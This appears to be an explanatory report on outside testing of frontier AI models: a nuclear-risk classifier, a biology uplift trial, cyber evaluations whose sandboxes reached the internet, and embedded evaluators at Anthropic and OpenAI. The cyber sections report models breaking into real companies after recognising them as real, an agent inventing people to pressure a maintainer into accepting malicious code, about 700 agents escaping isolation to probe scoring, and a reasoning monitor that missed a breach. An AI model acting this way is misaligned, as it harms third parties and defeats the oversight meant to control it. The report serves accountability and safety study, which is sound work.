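The approach works because a classifier can judge what a user is trying to do without knowing the correct answer, just as a security guard can recognise someone trying to break into a safe without knowing the combination. For the same reason, the classifier's score doesn't measure what Claude knows about weapons. NNSA's red-teaming examined that knowledge, but the results remain private.

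### What 300 test prompts can show

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the preliminary test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

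The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and its overall error rate was 3.8%, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, it would have missed about 11 of 220 harmful ones and correctly passed about 80 harmless ones.

That sample gives a reasonable estimate of the detection rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%, but a poor estimate of the false-positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 80 such conversations.

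Even a much lower false-positive rate matters, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. Suppose the classifier screens a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and catches about 95 of those. If it also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 is genuine. If it flags only 0.01% of them, it produces about 100 false alarms, and roughly half the flags are genuine. As with rare misbehaviour, confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

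A larger test would help only if its prompts resembled real conversations. Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising" than its synthetic prompts. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The score may also be too high if Anthropic refined the classifier on the same prompts it used for the final test, and its account does not mention a separate set. The published rates also do not show how well the classifier would catch a user who spread a dangerous request over many innocent-looking questions.

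When Anthropic described the project, the classifier was monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to Anthropic's other safeguards. Some Anthropic red-teamers who didn't know it was running sent Claude harmful prompts, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red-teamers did not write their prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic gave no detection or false-positive rates for real traffic.

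Anthropic also said that it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, so that others could build similar filters with NNSA. In a later statement, Anthropic listed the joint development of the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department. An Anthropic safety report from February 2026 still had a section on radiological and nuclear risks, but the company's June report on Mythos 5 does not. The public can't easily tell whether Anthropic has switched the classifier off or whether NNSA has stopped testing Claude.

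### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of biological uplift. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models.

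The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Their five tasks together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that causes no disease. The researchers kept the tasks unconnected so that nobody would learn to make anything dangerous.

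The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered the design before the trial and the statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the threshold for success on the virus task after the sessions had ended, but also before they learned who was in which group.

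Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five with only the internet (6.6%). The difference means little, because two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were far harder than they expected. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if models doubled the odds of completing the sequence.

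In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. This suggests the models helped people get started and get further, even if few finished.

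Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, and the estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful result, because it makes a large average effect unlikely for these people and these models.

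The transcripts suggest why the effect was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task, and novices would have had trouble noticing. Forty per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

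Models helped far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high, though the paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, which is a ratio of odds. The two groups scored about the same only on a set of long virology tasks. A developer that relied on short computer tests alone would therefore probably have overestimated how much these models helped novices in a laboratory.

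### Who paid for the trial and who ran it

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial and collected the data. Four of its researchers designed it with Luca Righetti of METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Active Site staff did most of the analysis, with one independent researcher. The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the developers whose models the trial tested helped to pay for it.

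The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it or over how Active Site ran the trial. A ten-member advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security also advised on the design. It assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board.

Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with design and operations. So did people from Johns Hopkins University, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also works as an evaluator at Anthropic. The paper's acknowledgements list them together, so it is not clear who gave which advice. The developers' cooperation mattered at least because outsiders cannot normally switch off a commercial model's safety classifiers.

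Registering the plan in advance and hiding the groups from the assessors made it hard to distort the results afterwards. These precautions don't protect the choice of question from influence, and a board that can authorise publication can presumably also refuse it. Such a board is justified when a paper might teach people something dangerous, but it would be easier to trust if none of its members represented a funder, particularly one from the industry under test.

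### Anthropic's claim about expert teams

Four months after the trial's publication, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 made the much more worrying claim that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Fable 5 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, and is open to the public.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it finds this hard to establish with full confidence. It judges that the model falls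 short of CB-2, but much less clearly than earlier models did.

The trial is mainly relevant to CB-1, because its participants resemble the people described in that definition. It gives some reason to doubt that mid-2025 models would have enabled many such people to make a weapon. But Mythos 5 came out about ten months after the newest model in the trial, and its users may also have become better at getting help from it. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

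The trial provides even less evidence on the claim about well-resourced actors, because a model that helps novices only a little could still help experts a lot. A state programme would employ trained scientists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more scientific expertise. If one in five of a model's suggestions is wrong, the model could be nearly useless to a novice but save weeks for an expert who can tell which one is wrong.

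The evidence for Anthropic's claim is suggestive but limited. The strongest result came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three teams had an expert in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three expert teams, and graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

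Anthropic took the generalists' top two places to suggest that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the experts' advantage. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not show how far ahead the experts would have been without it. The estimate of working days was the graders' opinion, and there was no second group of teams to check it against.

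Two other trials, also small, tested harmful uses more directly. One compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and the model helped significantly. The other gave the model to five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled in using AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it does not know whether they would have worked.

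Outside organisations supplied part of this evidence. Deloitte, a consulting firm, assembled a panel of biological defence specialists to red-team the model. SecureBio helped write several of the automated tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, contributed unpublished data on genetic sequences, which Mythos 5 could not have memorised in training. Dyno also had scores from 57 skilled people who had done one of the tasks given to Mythos 5, and the model did about as well as the best of them. Anthropic combined the results and made the final judgement itself.

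Because of that judgement, Anthropic released Fable 5 with new classifiers that block advanced biology research, and kept the unrestricted version for vetted users. A developer has little commercial reason to restrict part of its product, so the restriction makes the warning more credible, though warning that a model is powerful can also advertise it. In September, Anthropic reached a similar judgement about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

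A better test of the claim would have trained scientists do harmless laboratory work, some with a current model and others with only the internet. But by the time such a trial is published, the model is usually old. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier. Hong and colleagues were much faster, publishing less than eight months after their first session. A trial that began when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and took as long would be published in early 2027, months after the release of Mythos 5.1.

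## Tests with outside partners that reached real systems

The laboratory trial stayed safe by using harmless tasks, while cyber evaluations rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a model can attack made-up companies without touching real ones. In 2026, some sandboxes turned out to be connected to the internet. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into organisations that had no part in the tests, and agents tested by UK AISI tried to deceive real people.

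All three companies' incidents involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm that builds and runs cyber evaluations for developers. In these exercises, the model has to break into a fictional target's machine to find the hidden text.

### Anthropic's three breaches, then a fourth

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started checking its own tests on 23 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified three breaches by 24 July. It told Irregular and the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

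Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment gave it access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest of the three breaches dated from April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

The most serious breach involved Claude Opus 4.7, whose fictional target shared a name with a real company. In four runs the model took the real company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time it recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it collected to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's systems but stopped once it concluded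 that the target was real.

Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed led to these breaches, or about one in 23,500. The total covers every run in which Claude could have got online, not just those with a live connection, so the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them may be much higher. But a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect one-in-20,000 events to occur during testing.

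The count was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, including transcripts of a January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed this fourth breach on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

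In the same assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of its July account. It had described the breaches as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the model's biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, and says it relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

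### Meta and Google

Meta's case came out through the press. In early August, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. According to The News, Meta confirmed the breach and said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Irregular had told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, so Meta had probably known for about a week before the report.

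Google took longer to disclose its incidents. On 18 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. One company had the same name as the fictional target, as in the Opus 4.7 case, so the two models may have been doing the same exercise. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had not disclosed the incidents earlier because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google also said that Gemini had stopped in each case before doing further damage.

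If that account is right, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7. But it still entered three companies' systems before it stopped, and the companies might reasonably dispute that everything worked as intended. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure all three knew about the breaches, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google also notified the authorities.

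### UK AISI left the internet on deliberately

UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives two good reasons for allowing a model internet access in a cyber test: the institute's agents needed to download tools, and the institute wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. A sealed environment may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. The risk is that a model with internet access can reach real systems outside the simulated network, and if nothing blocks it, only its own restraint protects those systems.

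In late July the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A University of Texas at Dallas student uninvolved in the test had warned the maintainer about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it concedes that several cases came close to causing it.

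By these figures, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so one bad run made others more likely. An ordinary confidence interval would therefore be too narrow.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general-purpose security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour. There was no monitoring of the evaluation itself. The institute published its account on 4 August.

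The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no cyber filters. The institute accepts that the design of its test contributed. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and an error in some prompts made the task look impossible within the rules.

Some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the set-up doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour. Kumari describes two follow-up analyses from October in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack on the open-source project in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even when told that the target was a real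 person unrelated to the test.

### Who was responsible for containment

| Test | Who ran it | Who had to contain it | Who found the problem | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three breaches from April | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Irregular and Anthropic | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July, about three months after the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth breach, January | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Irregular and Anthropic | Anthropic, after a second search | 9 September, about eight months later |
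| Meta, date unclear | Meta and Irregular | Irregular, by Meta's account | Unclear | Early August, after a press report |
| Google, May | Irregular | Irregular, which left the connection open | Unclear; Irregular told developers in late July | 18 September, about four months later, after a press report |
| UK AISI, 25–28 July | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI, 28 July | 4 August, ten days after the first action |

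In its statement, Meta blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration. Anthropic said both companies could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the runs live or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's account is more convincing because, although Irregular left the connection open, a developer that supplies a model without its usual safeguards can check where the model will run.

### Does outside testing add risk?

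Each outside tester with an unguarded model is another place where containment can fail. A vendor that serves several developers can also make the same mistake with all of them, as Irregular did. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Yet keeping the tests in-house would not have removed the danger. Anthropic was running its own evaluations in an environment that Irregular had built, so Irregular was partly a supplier. Fortune (2026) calls them internal evaluations. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by escaping from a sealed sandbox. When Anthropic checked its own sandboxes, it found misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a breach outside. Outside testers' records also vary. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its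 evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

The tests also revealed misbehaviour in models that developers were already using for their own work. Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. UK AISI concludes more broadly that capable agents can do harm inside a developer's own research, where they may have privileged access, even when nobody intends any misuse. A developer that stopped outside testing would still have had the same model on its own computers.

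Still, a sealed test could have exposed this problem earlier, without attacks on strangers, if someone had thought to build one. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but that figure is harder to interpret because they acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

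The incidents are a stronger argument for better containment than for fewer outside tests. But they are a reason against giving models without safeguards to testers whose containment nobody has checked.

### Anthropic's halt and its new rules

Anthropic resumed its internal cyber tests after a brief pause. Its external tests, on unreleased models, stayed paused for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and had resumed by 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training.

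Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before each evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.
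- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision. The evaluator also confirms that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
- The prompt lists which targets and actions are allowed. It tells the model not to use the internet, where the old prompts had claimed there was none. A false claim of that kind gives a model grounds to treat real systems as part of the exercise.
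- An automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. It ends any run that goes out of scope and alerts a person.

Checking network traffic matters because a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a separate monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because it relied on reasoning that treated the systems as simulated.

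UK AISI is making similar changes. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test.

These rules would probably have prevented the Irregular breaches, which all depended on an open connection. They also give Anthropic more say over how outsiders test its models. During the halt, outside evaluators could not run cyber tests on Anthropic's unreleased models, while the company's own tests restarted sooner. There was a good reason for the halt, but a developer could use the same power to avoid an unwelcome test.

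### Liability, notice and shared standards

It is unclear from the public accounts who would pay if a test caused a victim serious losses. The developer removes the safeguards, the vendor builds the environment, and either may write the prompt. Anthropic said it would approach the engineering fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that was not an acceptance of legal liability. Someone harmed by UK AISI's test would have to seek compensation from a government, possibly a foreign one.

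There is also no common guarantee that victims will be told. Anthropic contacted its first three victims within three days of identifying the breaches, though it could not immediately reach one of them. UK AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, before publishing its report. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) had to ask Meta when it had detected its breach and told the victim, and whether it had told any federal agency.

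Public disclosure was even less consistent. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knew of the breaches only because the companies chose to disclose them. That was true of Anthropic, but Meta and Google confirmed theirs after journalists had found out, which strengthens the paper's case for independent verification. An outside check had already helped once, when Anthropic found its fourth breach while preparing transcripts for METR.

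Blunt Rochester wants federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. For now, Anthropic's rules cover only those who test its models, and a vendor with several clients may have to follow different rules for each one. Irregular says it has fixed all known problems and is working on safer methods.

Some basic facts about the old arrangements are also missing. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about the incidents. He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

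## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators could not have answered Casar's questions by testing Claude, because only sending tasks to a model does not show them whether the company's staff noticed odd traffic or whose job it was to read the logs.

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines this access as comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Most other outside testing covers only the model, and even white-box access leaves out the people and software around the model.

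### Why evaluators asked to come inside

Some of the danger from a model arises before its release, while developers use it in their own work, but auditors have usually arrived only shortly before launch. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* describes this as too little time to detect misaligned behaviour or to watch how the company uses the model internally.

Reading a developer's documents gives outside evaluators only some of the information they need. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated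 answers to such surveys. METR could show that the argument was weak, but without internal data it could not easily work out the right answer.

Charnock and colleagues add that working on site helps with security, because a developer can let visitors examine a sensitive system on its premises even if it would never send the same material out. Evaluators on site can also follow up a surprise by asking the staff who built the system. If something goes wrong later, an investigation can start sooner because the evaluators already know the company and have terms of access.

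The paper sets out seven choices for any such arrangement: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they visit, which terms protect each side, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns. The options for timing range from visits at the developer's discretion to unannounced visits, and those for publication range from publishing nothing to publishing a detailed report.

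Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and get whatever information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They would start with the monitoring of the developer's own AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of its models. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and in time to a government body if nobody inside the company dealt with them.

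### Three short visits

METR had worked with developers for years on looser terms. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described informal pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own agents, according to METR.

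After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its records. In its report of 26 August, METR put the number of agents in the test at about 1,200. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

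OpenAI and the evaluators first planned a two-day visit, but it grew to six days over three visits, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The evaluators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. The evaluators also handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. One person reading a message a minute would need about 29 working weeks to read 70,000 messages.

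OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access they eventually got. But the wish for future access, rather than money, put pressure on them. They disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

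California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

One researcher from METR and one from Redwood carried out a separate pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that they worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had, a stricter condition than in some of their earlier work.

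The monitoring reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI both found previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. These results are good evidence that embedded assessment works, since one or two people found real problems within weeks that they could hardly have found through an interface.

### The September pledges

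On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would follow, and spoke of giving evaluators "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

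Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, asking for control over their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In late September, the White House accord included independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but did not specify how it should work.

The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal when one company works for another, but the details an AI developer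 most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, can also be evidence of how dangerous the model is.

Both companies disputed the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

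### OpenAI dismisses three employees

Around the start of October, during these talks, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. The dismissed employees allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

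Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

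OpenAI denies the allegations. It says all three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" and said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They did not want to argue over the details in public, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

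Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the next month. The three also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which is harder to check. Evaluators inside a company rely on what staff tell them, so they would lose evidence if employees merely believed talking was risky.

### What the companies agreed to

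Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

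METR is the only evaluator on Anthropic's highest tier of access. Evaluators on the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is on the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns.

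Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic sets for evaluating frontier models. Evaluators need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's review does not yet meet all four.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors:

- Apollo Research is checking whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will test four claims: training did not reward such behaviour, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not tried it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
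- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also agreed, provisionally, on another review of monitoring.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's training.
- Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

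In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to establish this from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours and honest mistakes, but it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that nobody wrote down, and a reader who learns of a refusal still won't know what the engineer said.

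| Assessment | Staff | Duration | Access | Payment | Publication | What the developer may redact | May evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, monitoring | 1 | Three weeks, ending in March | Part of the agent-monitoring systems | None | Public account, 26 March | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face | Unclear | Six days over three visits | Internal records, but not the model itself | METR: none; Redwood: unclear | Public report, 26 August | Non-public information | In practice, yes |
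| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring | 2 | 21 July–11 August | Code, documents, some technical staff | METR: none; Redwood: unclear | Broad summary, 22 October | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR at Anthropic, speed of research | Unclear | 12 August–29 October | Data on training and unreleased models; interviews | None | Redacted report, 5 November | Any non-public information | Yes |
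| METR at Anthropic, October terms | 6 | Ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | None | No veto | Narrow, predefined categories | Yes, and METR may criticise them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | Four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | Unclear | Two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, and their effect on the conclusions |
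| Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the task | METR: none; others: unclear | Findings, after redaction | Confidential information | Major ones, by OpenAI's stated practice |

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but METR's *Featured Research* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credits for using their models).

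### METR's estimate of how far AI speeds up Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was accelerating the company's own research. If models greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic regards the project as separate from the evaluators it promised in September because the project began earlier, but this is the fullest example so far of what outside evaluators can produce with deep access.

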